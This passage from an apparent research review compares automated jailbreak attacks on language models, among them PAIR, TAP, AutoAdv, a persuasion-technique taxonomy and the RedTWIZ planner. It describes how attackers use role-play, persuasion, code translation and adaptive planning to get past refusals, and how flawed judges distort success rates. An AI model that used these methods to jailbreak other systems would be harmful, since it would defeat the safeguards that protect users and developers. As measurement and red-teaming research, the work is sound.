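These averages aren't comparable with PAIR's, because they include failed requests. Dividing each by its success rate gives the total queries per success, which is 22.5 / 0.84 = 26.8 with the full prompt and 35.0 / 0.82 = 42.7 with the simpler one. TAP therefore needed about 60% more queries per success with the simpler prompt. PAIR needed about 115% more, although its published averages rose much less than TAP's.

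Fifty requests are too few to establish that the success rates contradict PAIR's result, though they appear to. The interval for TAP's 2-point drop runs from a gain of about 13 points to a loss of about 17, so the true loss could be nearly as large as the one Chao and colleagues measured. Alternatively, the samples may matter less in TAP, whose wider search could make up for an attacker that writes weaker prompts on average.

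The simpler prompt also changed much more than the sample attacks. Mehrotra and colleagues describe it as the full prompt without the detailed examples, but a comparison of the two texts shows other differences:

- The attacker no longer writes a self-assessment before each new prompt.
- The prompt no longer explains the scores, or tells the attacker to work out what has and hasn't succeeded so far.
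- The advice to try something new after repeating the same approach is gone.
- The task itself has a new description. The full prompt describes a chat with another model, while the simpler one asks the attacker to rephrase a prompt it receives.

Any of these changes could have affected the number of queries, and the last could have raised it without making the attacks any worse. TAP's off-topic check deletes some prompts before they reach the target, and these don't count as queries. An attacker that stays on topic has fewer prompts deleted, so it sends more to the target. In the copper heron example, an attacker told to rephrase "tell me the password" is probably less likely to ask for a poem about wading birds.

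These deletions, or something like them, seem to have kept TAP's searches small. With the full prompt, the 50 requests took about 1,125 queries in total. Even if each of the 42 successes had needed only one query, the eight failures could have averaged at most about 135, well below the 340 that the settings allow. Counts of the deleted prompts under each version would show whether the simpler prompt made the attacker worse or only kept it on topic.

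### The tactics stayed in the prompt

Neither test removed the tactics. TAP's simpler prompt keeps the general advice from PAIR's original prompt, which includes disguise and role-play. The template for PAIR's three later prompts gives the assigned tactic twice in the instructions, before the samples. An attacker without samples could therefore still read what kind of attack to write, whichever PAIR prompt Chao and colleagues cut down.

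In the copper heron example, deleting the sample removes the two lighthouse keepers, but the attacker still has the instruction to place its request inside a fictional scene. The PAIR and TAP experiments therefore measure what worked examples add for an attacker that already has the names of some tactics, but not what the names add.

The results are equally consistent with the tactic names helping a lot or very little. The name "role-play" may be enough to prompt a model to draw on the jailbreaks in its training data, in which case most of the list's benefit would remain after the examples were removed. But a model trained on those jailbreaks might have tried role-play anyway, and then the name would add almost nothing.

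A cleaner experiment would test four versions of one attacker: with tactics and sample attacks, with tactics only, with sample attacks only, and with neither. The target, judge, search and budget would stay the same. The versions without sample attacks would include neutral samples, such as a correctly formatted answer that simply asks for the password, so that format doesn't affect the comparison. Comparing the tactics-only version with the version that has neither would show what the tactic names add by themselves.

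The version with samples only would be harder to interpret than it looks, because human-written samples still give the attacker human tactics. For example, a story about two lighthouse keepers shows the attacker how to use role-play even if the word "role-play" appears nowhere in the prompt.

### Later experiments that remove more

The closest later experiment is in *AutoAdv* (Reddy, Saban and Zagula, 2025), which removed the examples and the tactics separately. Its attacker, xAI's Grok 3 Mini, rewrites a harmful request to make it look innocent, then converses with the target for up to six turns. The attacker's prompt contains sample jailbreaks and "seed strategies", which are ready-made ways of rewriting a request. For the opening message, for instance, the attacker has to use at least three of six listed rewriting methods.

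Each test used 100 requests drawn at random from AdvBench and HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the complete system succeeded on 95%. Removing the sample jailbreaks lowered the rate to 78%, a drop of 17 points (interval about 8 to 26), the same as PAIR's. Removing the seed strategies lowered it to 86%, a drop of 9 points (interval about 1 to 17) that is only just distinguishable from chance.

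The samples seem to matter more than the strategies, but the 8-point gap between the two reduced versions could be due to chance. When Reddy and colleagues switched off the part of the system that adjusts how random the attacker's writing is, the success rate fell by 7 points, only slightly less than when they removed the human strategies.

The 9 points may understate how much human tactics contribute to this attacker, because it apparently still had two other sources of them. One is the set of sample jailbreaks, which people wrote using such tactics. The other is the pattern manager, a component that searches each successful attack for keywords matching 28 predefined categories, including role-play and hypothetical scenarios. It then adds the five highest-ranked techniques to the attacker's prompt, with up to three successful attacks as examples. An attacker that starts without seed strategies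 can therefore receive the names of human tactics after its first success. It could even have them from the first request, because the system saves these records between sessions.

Reddy and colleagues tested the system without the pattern manager, and the rate fell to 89%, but the seed strategies were apparently still in place. Each experiment they describe removes only one component. Removing the samples, the strategies and the pattern manager together would have tested the list much better.

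The pattern manager also makes the intervals above too narrow. They are calculated as if each request were an independent trial, but a lucky success on an early request can help the attacker with later ones.

The judge, GPT-4o-mini, marks each reply out of 15. It gives five points for not refusing, and one to five points each for how convincing and how specific the reply is. A reply needs more than 7.5 points to count as a success, so any reply that doesn't refuse passes unless it gets the lowest mark for both qualities. The drops in this experiment therefore mostly reflect more refusals, and are weak evidence of whether the answers were useful.

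*ASTRA* (2025) gives some indirect evidence that written tactics help. The system writes its own strategies from earlier attempts and sorts them into effective, promising and ineffective libraries, which its attacker draws on. Removing the effective library lowered the attacker's average success rate to 58.6%, and removing either of the other two lowered it to about 65%. Raw records of past attempts worked less well than the strategies, which suggests that an attacker benefits from having the lessons of those attempts spelled out. But because a machine wrote the strategies, the experiment can't show whether an attacker needs human ones.

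*AutoRedTeamer* (2025) compares human and machine contributions, but it changes the library of attacks that its system can choose from, not a list in an attacker's prompt. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the system succeeded 75% of the time with only human-developed attacks and 78% with only attacks that its own agent had proposed. With both, it succeeded 82% of the time according to the results table and 86% according to the text beside it. Removing the human attacks from the full library therefore lowered the success rate by either 4 or 8 points, depending on which figure is right. The 3-point advantage of the machine's attacks over the human ones means little, because reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 3,000 trials of each.

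None of these experiments removes only the human tactics from an attacker's prompt. Comparing PAIR with *Jailbreak-Zero* or other systems designed to start without human tactics doesn't isolate the effect of the tactics either, because the search and the number of attempts also differ.

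## How large is that effect beside those of the search, the judge and the attacker model?

Changes to the search or the judge have affected success rates much more than changes to the attacker's prompt. Switching the attacker model has had about the same effect as removing the worked examples. Mehrotra and colleagues tested several altered versions of TAP against GPT-4 Turbo on the same 50 requests, so most of these effects can be compared directly. Vicuna generated the attacks in every version, and GPT-4 classified the final results as successes or failures.

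| Version of TAP | Success rate | Queries per request | Total queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 84% | 22.5 | 27 |
| Simpler attacker prompt | 82% | 35.0 | 43 |
| No off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 | 77 |
| No branching | 48% | 33.1 | 69 |
| Llama Guard as evaluator, no off-topic check | 26% | 78.7 | 303 |
| GPT-3.5 as evaluator | 4% | 4.4 | 110 |

The last column is the number of queries per request divided by the success rate.

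### Branching and the off-topic check

Without branching, the attacker writes one new version of a prompt in each round instead of four. To compensate for this much smaller search, Mehrotra and colleagues repeated it 40 times per request and counted a success if any repetition worked. The success rate still fell by 36 points (interval about 19 to 53), likely because the repetitions overlapped, as they had seen with PAIR's streams, which also share a starting point.

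Most of the 40 repetitions for each failed request must have ended almost at once. All 50 requests together took about 1,655 queries, so the 26 failures averaged at most 63 each, or fewer than two per repetition, although each repetition could run for ten rounds. The reason may be that a search with one prompt per round has nothing left to send when the off-topic check deletes that prompt. Some of the 36 points may therefore come from the check rather than from a lack of variety. PAIR, which has neither branching nor the check, reached 44% on the same target.

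Removing the off-topic check raises the number of queries because the target receives prompts that TAP would have deleted. The success rate may fall because TAP keeps only ten prompts after each round, and off-topic prompts can take those places. Off-topic prompts get low scores, but so does a good prompt that the target refuses, and the program breaks ties arbitrarily. In the copper heron example, ten poems about wading birds could displace the one request that was making progress. The increase in queries is a firmer result than the 12-point drop in success, which amounts to only six requests and has an interval running from a 4-point gain to a 28-point loss.

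Mehrotra and colleagues also tried an evaluator that reported only success or failure instead of a score from 1 to 10. TAP then succeeded on 86% of requests, with an average of 23.4 queries per request. With this evaluator, every prompt left at the end of a round has failed, so all the prompts tie and the choice of which ten to keep is arbitrary. TAP did just as well as it had with scores, which suggests that picking the high scorers adds little on this target and that the tree helps mostly through its branching.

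### The attacker model

Chao and colleagues ran PAIR with three attacker models against Vicuna, on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. Mixtral succeeded on 88%, Vicuna on 78% and GPT-3.5 on 69%. If every failed request used the full 90 queries, the attackers needed about 22, 45 and 69 queries per success. The gap between Mixtral and GPT-3.5 is 19 points (interval about 8 to 30), close to the 17 points that PAIR lost without its sample attacks.

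Chao and colleagues suggest two causes for this order. The first is GPT-3.5's safety training, which Mixtral and Vicuna lack and which makes it harder to use a model to write attacks. The second is the reply format. PAIR's program writes the first few characters of an open model's answer but can't do this for GPT-3.5, which tended to invent an "improvement" in its first answer, when there was no earlier attempt to improve on. Size doesn't explain the order, because the paper lists GPT-3.5 as the largest of the three models.

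The experiment can't separate these causes. Running Mixtral without the prewritten opening would show how much the format matters. If it matters a lot, sample attacks could help GPT-3.5 more than they help Mixtral, because they also show the correct answer format.

### A judge that stops the search too early

The judge in these experiments steers and stops the search, then determines what counts as a success. Mehrotra and colleagues kept GPT-4 for the final count and changed only the evaluator used during the search. With GPT-3.5 in that role, TAP's success rate fell from 84% to 4%.

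The attacker's instructions were unchanged. GPT-3.5, as the judge, wrongly marked replies as successful, so TAP stopped searching, and GPT-4 then rejected those replies. For example, if the target answers a request for the password with "Of course! A good password should always stay secret," a weak judge might mistake the cheerful opening for compliance and end the search on its first attempt.

A judge that only matched phrases did equally badly. It counted any reply as a success unless the reply contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry", and the final success rate, as scored by GPT-4, was again 4%. This version had no off-topic check, so under TAP's usual settings a single search in which the judge counted no reply as a success would have used 340 queries. All 50 searches together used about 280, so every one must have ended with a reply that the judge counted as a success, which makes the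 run's success rate 100% by its own judge.

Early stopping can't fully explain the low success rate with Llama Guard as the evaluator, because those searches averaged 78.7 queries. The missing off-topic check can't fully explain it either, since TAP without the check still reached 72% with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

### Six judges compared with people

Chao and colleagues tested six possible judges on 100 prompts and replies, about half of them jailbreaks, and compared each judge with the majority vote of three expert annotators. A false positive is a harmless reply that the judge labels a jailbreak, and a false negative is a jailbreak that it misses.

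| Judge | Agreement | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Classifier from a 2023 competition | 81% | 11% | 30% |
| Keyword rule from GCG | 80% | 23% | 16% |
| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% | 7% | 51% |
| BERT classifier | 66% | 4% | 74% |

They chose Llama Guard because they cared most about avoiding false positives and wanted an open model that others could rerun. The sample has only about 50 harmless replies, so 7% is three or four of them, and the smaller gaps in that column mean little.

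Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how such errors distort a success rate. For single replies, the measured rate is on average

t × a + f × (1 − a),

where a is the true share of successes, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is its false positive rate. If half the replies are real successes, GPT-4 would report about 55%, Llama Guard 30% and the BERT classifier 15%. A true difference between two attacker prompts shrinks by a factor of t − f, which is 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.46 for Llama Guard. Llama Guard could therefore hide more than half of a tactic list's benefit.

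This assumes that the error rates stay constant, and they clearly don't. PAIR never succeeded against Claude-2, which means Llama Guard classified roughly 9,000 replies without a false alarm. A 7% error rate would have produced about 630. Plain refusals are easy to judge, so a judge's error rate depends on what the target writes, which depends on how the attacker asks.

### When the errors favour one attack

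Comparing two attacks with the same judge is still unfair if the judge makes different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with two target models that both have a true success rate of 50%. A judge that is 80% accurate on each can still produce measured rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. The judge's errors alone cause that 14-point gap, which is nearly as large as the effect of PAIR's sample attacks.

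The comparison of TAP and PAIR has this problem. On GPT-4 Turbo, human labelling lowered TAP's success rate from 84% to 76% but raised PAIR's from 44% to 58%. (The increase is also hard to square with Mehrotra and colleagues' estimate that GPT-4 missed no real successes.)

The distortion can be larger with recent models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran both PAIR and TAP on Anthropic's Opus 4.8. A fast scorer guided each search, then five models from different companies rechecked every success it had reported, and four of the five had to agree. They upheld only 15.5% of PAIR's reported successes, compared with 54.4% of TAP's. I calculate from the published counts that the scorer had marked about 49% of PAIR's attempts and 16% of TAP's as successes. After the recheck, the rates were 7.7% for PAIR and 8.5% for TAP, so PAIR's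 threefold lead disappeared. The final ranking is only approximate because PAIR covered fewer requests.

Even the five judges were far apart. Of the 6,840 attempts they reviewed, GPT-6 Astra Pro called 66.5% harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash 20.0%.

Researchers disagree about how bad judges are in general. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels on replies to five attacks, including PAIR, and found the judges little better than chance. But people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample lacked most of the refusals that are easy to judge. The counts imply that only 22% of the flagged replies were harmful, although the paper prints the percentages the other way round.

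*GuidedBench* (2025) reports much higher agreement between three language models and two human experts, 88% to 97% on 700 randomly chosen examples. Random samples probably contain more easy cases, which would explain part of the difference.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judging methods on two sets of human labels. On the harder set, which contained no refusals, the best method was 95.2% accurate. It splits a request into smaller questions and scores each answer. The JailbreakBench method was 85.5% accurate on the same set, where calling every reply a failure would have been 78% accurate, and more than a third of the replies it counted as successes were failures. Both methods used the same underlying model, so a judge's instructions can matter a great deal, as well as its underlying model.

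### Why PAIR has several success rates

PAIR's published success rates against Vicuna include 100%, 94%, 93%, 88% and 78%. The 100% comes from the first version and the 94% from Mehrotra and colleagues' rerun. The other three come from the 2024 version, which used different requests, a different judge and a larger budget. The 78% was also obtained with a different attacker model from the 93% and 88%. A new attack reported to beat "PAIR's success rate" may therefore have beaten any of these figures.

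Query counts can mislead in the same way. Mehrotra and colleagues include failed requests in their averages, so a reader who misses this could conclude that PAIR had become slower when only the way of calculating the average had changed.

The query budget can also change how much a tactic list appears to help. Suppose each prompt has a 1% chance of success without the list and a 2% chance with it, and attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in n queries is then 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance per prompt. With PAIR's budget of 90 queries, the attacker succeeds on 60% of requests without the list and 84% with it. With TAP's maximum of 340, the rates are 97% and almost 100%, so the list would look nearly useless even though it still doubles the chance of success per prompt.

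### What a fair test has to hold fixed

A fair test of a tactic list changes the list and keeps everything else in the loop the same:

- **Target and requests.** Both attackers face the same version of the target, on the same requests and in the same period, because companies update their models.
- **Attacker model.** The model, its randomness settings and any help with the reply format stay the same. The result may still apply only to that model.
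- **Search.** The number of streams, branches and rounds stays the same, as do the rules for deleting prompts. Since a wide search may make up for a weak prompt, it would help to repeat the test with a narrow one.
- **Budget.** Both attackers get the same maximum number of queries. Researchers report success rates at several points along the way, include failed requests in the averages, and count the prompts deleted before they reached the target.
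- **Judge.** The same judge guides both searches, and a separate one makes the final count. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several apparent successes per request instead of stopping at the first, which would also limit the damage from a false alarm.

Repeated runs are necessary too, given the 5-point gap between the two runs of PAIR's complete prompt.

Another useful control is to send each request unchanged as many times as the budget allows. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests 50 times each to Llama 2 7B at a very random setting, and 83% of the requests drew at least one apparent success. Many of those requests were fairly innocent, so the figure is weak evidence about Llama 2's safety, but it shows how much of a success rate can come from repetition alone.

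The judge's errors need a separate check against human labels for replies to both versions of the attacker. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) does this for attacks that use pictures. A human annotator labelled 250 replies from four versions of the attack, including extra replies near the judge's threshold, where a small error can change the verdict. The judge's verdicts matched the annotator's only 80% of the time, but correcting the errors changed each version's success rate by at most about 7 percentage points and left the main rankings the same.

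## Which tactics account for the successes?

Role-play accounts for nearly all of PAIR's successes on Vicuna. The tactics can rank completely differently on other targets, so a list that works well on one target may work poorly on another.

### Role-play's 82 of 88

The 2024 version of PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 requests with Vicuna as the target. Chao and colleagues examined the three attacker prompts separately and found that the role-playing prompt accounted for 82 of the 88 successes. They write that role-playing was the most effective "across the board" and that authority endorsement was typically the least effective.

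The other two prompts therefore added at most six requests. The true number may be lower, because the attacker's wording is partly random and another run of the role-playing prompt might have succeeded on some of the six. Two runs of PAIR's complete prompt on these same requests differed by five successes, so a gain of six could easily be luck. Logical appeal and authority may also work on many of the other 82 requests, so they could add little to role-play even if each works well alone.

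The 82 successes also belong to the whole role-playing prompt, including its fill-in-the-blank samples and its advice on disguise, and not to role-play alone.

Vicuna is too weak a target to settle the ranking. Chao and colleagues tried ten popular prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. Many of these fixed prompts are instructions to adopt an unrestricted persona. On average they succeeded on 56% of requests with Vicuna, 20% with GPT-3.5, 17% with Gemini and 3% with GPT-4. They never worked on Llama-2 or either Claude model. Since prompts copied from a website work on Vicuna more than half the time, a high score for role-play there is weak evidence of how it would do against a better-defended model.

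PAIR's own prompts show the same drop. Of those that succeeded on Vicuna, most presumably role-plays, 27% also worked on GPT-4 and 1% on Llama-2. PAIR also had too few successes on the strongest targets to rank three tactics reliably, with four on Llama-2, three on Claude-1 and none on Claude-2.

### Forty ways to persuade

PAIR took its logical-appeal and authority tactics from a taxonomy that Zeng, Lin and colleagues compiled in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (2024). They collected 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology, marketing and language processing, and grouped them into 15 strategies. The techniques include respectable ones, such as citing evidence or an expert, and disreputable ones, such as threats and false promises.

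Each tactic on the list has a name, a definition and a harmless example of someone persuading a friend to quit smoking. For logical appeal, the example gives the health risks of cigarettes and the benefits of stopping now.

Ordinary models often refused to rewrite requests with these techniques. Zeng and colleagues found one prompt that got GPT-4 to rewrite a single harmful request, and used it to produce three versions for each technique. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the resulting 120 examples. The fine-tuned model takes a request and the name of a technique, and returns a persuasive version of the request. For the copper heron password, "time pressure" might produce a message saying that the ferry leaves in five minutes and the gate needs the password now, and "social proof" might produce one saying that every other assistant in the harbour has already read its password out.

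The program gives this attacker model the name of one technique at a time, not a list to choose from, and the model has learned from its training examples how to apply it.

In the first experiment, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 write 42 harmful requests, three for each of 14 risk categories. The rewriting model produced 20 versions of every request with each of 40 techniques, or 33,600 prompts in all, and the researchers sent them to GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. GPT-3.5 blocked the original requests. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were the most effective techniques, and more than 60% of their prompts succeeded in some categories, while threats were much less effective.

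These figures are shares of prompts, so they aren't comparable with PAIR's success rates, which are shares of requests. The design is otherwise well suited to ranking tactics, because every technique got the same number of attempts on the same requests.

The ranking of tactics also depended on what the attacker wanted. Logical appeal was highly effective for getting unlicensed legal advice but less so for political campaigning, where negative emotional appeal did better. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a developer can't remove the risk by blocking a few techniques. The finding is plausible, but each combination of technique and category covers only three requests in 20 versions each, so one unusually easy request could raise the success rate for a whole category.

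### What ten trials means

The best-known result from this paper is a success rate of at least 92% on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "in 10 trials". One trial runs through all 40 techniques, each in a new conversation, so ten trials allow up to 400 prompts per request.

This second experiment used the 50 AdvBench requests from PAIR's first version. Zeng and colleagues retrained the rewriting model on 230 prompts that had succeeded in the first experiment, and stopped at the first success. They also ran PAIR for comparison, with 40 streams to match the 40 techniques, according to the January 2024 preprint. With three rounds per stream, PAIR also had up to 120 prompts.

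| Target | PAIR, up to 120 prompts | Persuasion, up to 120 prompts | Persuasion, up to 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 30% | 68% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | 54% | 88% | 92% |
| Claude-1 | 4% | 0% | – |
| Claude-2 | 4% | 0% | – |

With the extra 280 prompts, the attack succeeded on 12 more of the 50 requests on Llama-2, but only two more on GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues describe the attack's performance on the Claude models as very limited even with ten trials.

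The success rate after this many attempts can be high even if each prompt is very unlikely to work. If every prompt had the same independent chance of success, a chance of about 0.9% would be enough to reach 68% within 120 prompts. Some requests are easier than others, but most prompts on Llama-2 must have failed.

Persuasion clearly beat PAIR on three targets, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tactics, because the rewriting model had been trained on successes that took 33,600 queries to GPT-3.5, while PAIR's attacker had no such training. PAIR did better on the Claude models, but by only two requests.

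The second experiment also can't easily show which techniques caused the successes. Because the program stops at the first success, it tries a technique near the end of the sequence only when the earlier ones have failed. If the order is fixed, the easy requests count as successes for the early techniques.

### Is authority strong or weak?

Authority endorsement was among the best of the 40 persuasion techniques in Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy, but usually the worst of the three tactics Chao and colleagues used. The results are compatible because those three included role-play, which isn't one of the 40. The closest entry in the taxonomy is probably storytelling. Zeng and colleagues present persuasion as an alternative to role-play and invented scenes, and report that fewer than 10% of their prompts overlapped with such methods.

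The experiments also differ in how faithfully the attacker used its tactic. Zeng and colleagues found that 92.9% of the rewritten prompts applied the intended technique correctly. PAIR's attacker had more freedom, and in the slot-machine conversation described earlier, it never cited an authority even though it had the authority prompt. That is only one conversation, but if the attacker often failed to use its tactic, PAIR's authority result partly measures how well Mixtral follows instructions.

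The targets differed too, and GPT-3.5 may be more susceptible to appeals to authority than Vicuna is. Running both attackers on both targets would help separate these explanations.

### The same attacks on thirty models

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come close to that test in *Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs*. They ran PAIR and the persuasion attack on 30 targets, with requests from HarmBench. The two attacks were almost level on average but often far apart on individual models, as this selection shows.

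| Target | PAIR | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 47.5% | 79.8% |
| Llama-2 7B | 9.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama-2 13B | 15.0% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 7.5% |
| o3-mini | 17.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.8% | 53.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 57.5% | 12.5% |
| Average of all 30 | 30.3% | 31.6% |

Persuasion did better on 14 targets, PAIR did better on 14, and they tied on two. Which method did better differed even between two sizes of Llama-2, from the same developer and generation. On Vicuna, where role-play had seemed the most effective tactic, persuasion did better by 32 points.

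PAIR and the persuasion attack also differ in their search and their attacker model, so their results can't be attributed to tactics alone. For instance, PAIR revises its prompts after a refusal, which may help more on some targets than on others. But the two attacks differ in the same ways on every target, so if one tactic or search were simply better, it should have outperformed the other on most of the 30 models.

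Yang and colleagues also built their own attack from 154 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement. When they tried biases one at a time, success rates varied widely and no single bias was consistently best. They describe the effect of each as "context- and model-dependent". Some pairs of biases worked better together than alone, while others interfered with each other.

Their final attacker, trained to pick combinations of biases that succeed, averaged a 60.1% success rate across the 30 targets. The hot-hand fallacy, a belief that a winning streak will continue, appeared in 33.5% of its successful prompts, confirmation bias in 28.7% and authority bias in 26.8%. A bias can be common among the successes simply because the attacker uses it often, so these percentages don't show which biases work best. Measuring that would also require the number of failed prompts that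 contained each bias.

### Other measurements by model

Several recent studies compare persuasive requests with plain ones without settling which tactic works best. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested seven classic principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini. The model complied with 33.3% of the plain requests and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. The news site PsyPost, in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that the study covered 28,000 conversations and that the requests included calling the user a jerk and explaining how to make a regulated anaesthetic. Asking for an insult is much milder than most requests in AdvBench, which may be why the model often complied without persuasion.

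In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) then tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash in 126,000 conversations. They found that persuasion again raised compliance, so the effect isn't confined to older models. But this is still an average over seven principles, so it doesn't show which of them to put in a short list.

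In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), which uses requests in Indian languages, persuasive framing raised the success rate by 31.6 points on Gemma3-4B and by 39.1 points on Qwen3-8B. On a set of Punjabi requests, forcing the target to answer in English also raised the average success rate, from 69% to 82%. A ranking of tactics from English-language tests might therefore not hold in Punjabi.

*Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* (2025) ranks the tactics separately for each target model and calls each ranking a persuasion profile. Its persuasive prompts succeeded between about 28% and 72% of the time, depending on the target. Separate profiles make sense here because a single average ranking might not describe any of the models well.

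### A planner that learns which tactic works

In *RedTWIZ*, Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) describe a system that works out its own ranking for each target. They built it for an Amazon competition in which university teams attacked coding assistants defended by other teams. All the defenders started from the same base system, so differences between them came mostly from the defences.

Each "tactic" here is a separate multi-turn attack program rather than a line in a prompt. One asks the target to translate code from another programming language into Python, and another asks it to complete a partly written program. A third starts with an ordinary coding question and gradually asks for more. Red-DAT uses a small trained network to steer its attacker model. RedTreez chooses from a tree of strategies, such as telling a story about a king, and relies heavily on role-play. PAIR was also available.

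A planner decided which attack to use next. In a probing stage it tried the attacks on a defender to see how they did, and in the tournament it gave each attack the score

success rate so far + c × √(ln n / nᵢ),

where n is the number of conversations so far, nᵢ is the number that used this attack, and c controls how much the planner explores. The second term is large for an attack with few tries, so the planner returns to neglected attacks now and then. Otherwise it uses whatever has worked.

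The table gives success rates against five unnamed defenders, with the number of conversations in brackets. Each defender had 200 conversations. The table omits an attack about security events, which the planner used only three times.

| Attack | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Defender 4 | Defender 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code translation | 43.5% (69) | 16.2% (74) | 63% (127) | 76.7% (73) | 20% (45) |
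| Code completion | 0% (2) | 28.6% (42) | 25.8% (31) | 54% (37) | 17.4% (69) |
| Escalating coding questions | 25.2% (111) | 21.8% (32) | 16.7% (42) | 54% (37) | 12.2% (74) |
| Red-DAT | – | 28.5% (49) | – | 66.7% (48) | 8.3% (12) |
| RedTreez | 0% (3) | – | – | 40% (5) | – |
| PAIR | 13.3% (15) | – | – | – | – |

Code translation produced about half of all successes from 39% of the conversations. It had the highest success rate on four of the five defenders, although its lead on Defender 5 is so small that it could easily be chance. On Defender 2, it had the lowest rate of the four attacks that the planner used regularly, though that gap could also be chance. The planner still used code translation in more conversations there than any other attack.

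Red-DAT succeeded in about 43% of its conversations overall and code completion in about 29%, but these pooled rates are misleading because nearly half of Red-DAT's conversations were with Defender 4, the easiest target. The two attacks did equally well on Defender 2, and code completion had the higher rate on Defender 5.

### Why the planner rarely used role-play

RedTreez succeeded in eight of the 1,000 conversations. Horal and colleagues suggest that its tone and role-playing style were too unlike the ordinary coding requests the defenders had trained on. The defenders often refused even harmless prompts and tended to reject anything unusual, which for a coding assistant would include a story about a king.

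This is a guess, and the researchers say only "likely", but it fits the results. The attacks that looked most like normal programming work accounted for most of the conversations. It may also explain why role-play did so well on Vicuna, a general chatbot for which a story is an ordinary request.

However, rare use is weak evidence that an attack is bad. The eight tournament conversations provide almost no evidence by themselves, since even an attack with a true success rate of 40% would fail three times in a row about one time in five. The planner presumably also got poor results in the probing stage, but a few unlucky conversations there can be enough to make it avoid an attack.

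An offline test shows that a planner can leave an effective attack unused. When Horal and colleagues used seven attacks equally often against Llama 3.1 8B, RedTreez succeeded in 25 of 28 conversations, one of the best results. A different planner, which also favoured attacks that had succeeded early, then never used RedTreez in 200 conversations with the same model because its other choices worked well enough.

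Tests without a planner avoid this problem, and in them the ranking of attacks also changes with the target model. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the security-events attack, which asks for explanations instead of code, succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 32% for code completion. On Amazon's Nova Pro, the security-events attack succeeded 44.5% of the time, compared with 92% for code completion.

An experiment's set-up can change the results as much as the target does. Horal and colleagues cite a 42% success rate for the persuasion attack on GPT-4o, while Yang and colleagues measured 7.5%.

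### Choosing a short list

A short list of the highest-scoring tactics may be a poor one, because those tactics may succeed on the same requests. Suppose role-play succeeds on 60 of 100 requests, storytelling on 55, and logical appeal on only 20. If role-play also succeeds on all 55 requests where storytelling works, adding storytelling gains nothing. If logical appeal succeeds on 15 requests that role-play misses, it is the better second choice despite its low score. Choosing well therefore requires results for each request, not just an average for each tactic.

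The same reasoning applies across targets. PAIR's six extra requests are a small gain if logical appeal and authority take up two-thirds of the streams, but Vicuna was the target where role-play needed the least help. Against a model thoroughly trained to resist role-play, logical appeal and authority could account for most of the successes. The wide swings between PAIR and persuasion in Yang's results make a mix of tactics look worthwhile.

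Merging similar tactics can keep a short list varied. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) reduces the persuasion techniques to six categories, including one for logic and evidence and another for authority and social norms. Its researchers chose the techniques that seemed most relevant to jailbreaks, but did not measure which combination succeeds on the most requests. Still, a list with one tactic from each category is probably safer for an unfamiliar target than the six best techniques from the GPT-3.5 experiment, because several of those may fail for the same reason.

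Learning the order of attacks by trying them on the target model can work much better than any fixed list. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Horal and colleagues' system succeeded in 29% of conversations when it used its attacks equally and in 65.5% when its planner chose which to use. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose only from 78% to 84%, because nearly every attack already worked.

The planner had 200 probing conversations before each of these tests, and enough of them succeeded for it to learn from. A target that complies with one prompt in a hundred provides far less information. At the 0.9% success rate estimated above for persuasion on Llama-2, 30 attempts with a tactic would all fail about three times in four. If the judge reports only success or failure, PAIR's 90 queries are too few to discover which tactic works on such a target, so the tactics in the prompt have to be chosen another way.

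## Can an attacker that starts without human tactics do as well?

Some attackers can do as well without starting from human tactics, as long as they learn from the target's replies and keep what they learn. An attacker that writes its prompts without seeing those replies does no better than sending the request unchanged. AutoDAN-Turbo, which writes its own tactic list, is the strongest case for starting without human tactics, but adding them improved even its list.

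### The plain baseline

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 attacks on 33 models, using the same requests and the same scoring method throughout. The text part has 400 harmful requests. A fine-tuned Llama 2 13B judges the replies, except on requests for copyrighted text, where a program checks whether the reply contains that text. A clear attempt to comply counts as a success even if the answer is wrong.

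One of the 18 attacks, "zero-shot", is the simplest kind of unguided attack. A model receives the request and writes prompts for it, with no tactics and no feedback from the target. Another, "stochastic few-shot", also has no human tactics, but it gives the attacker a sample of its own earlier prompts, favouring those that did best. Both methods come from Perez and colleagues' early work on automated red-teaming.

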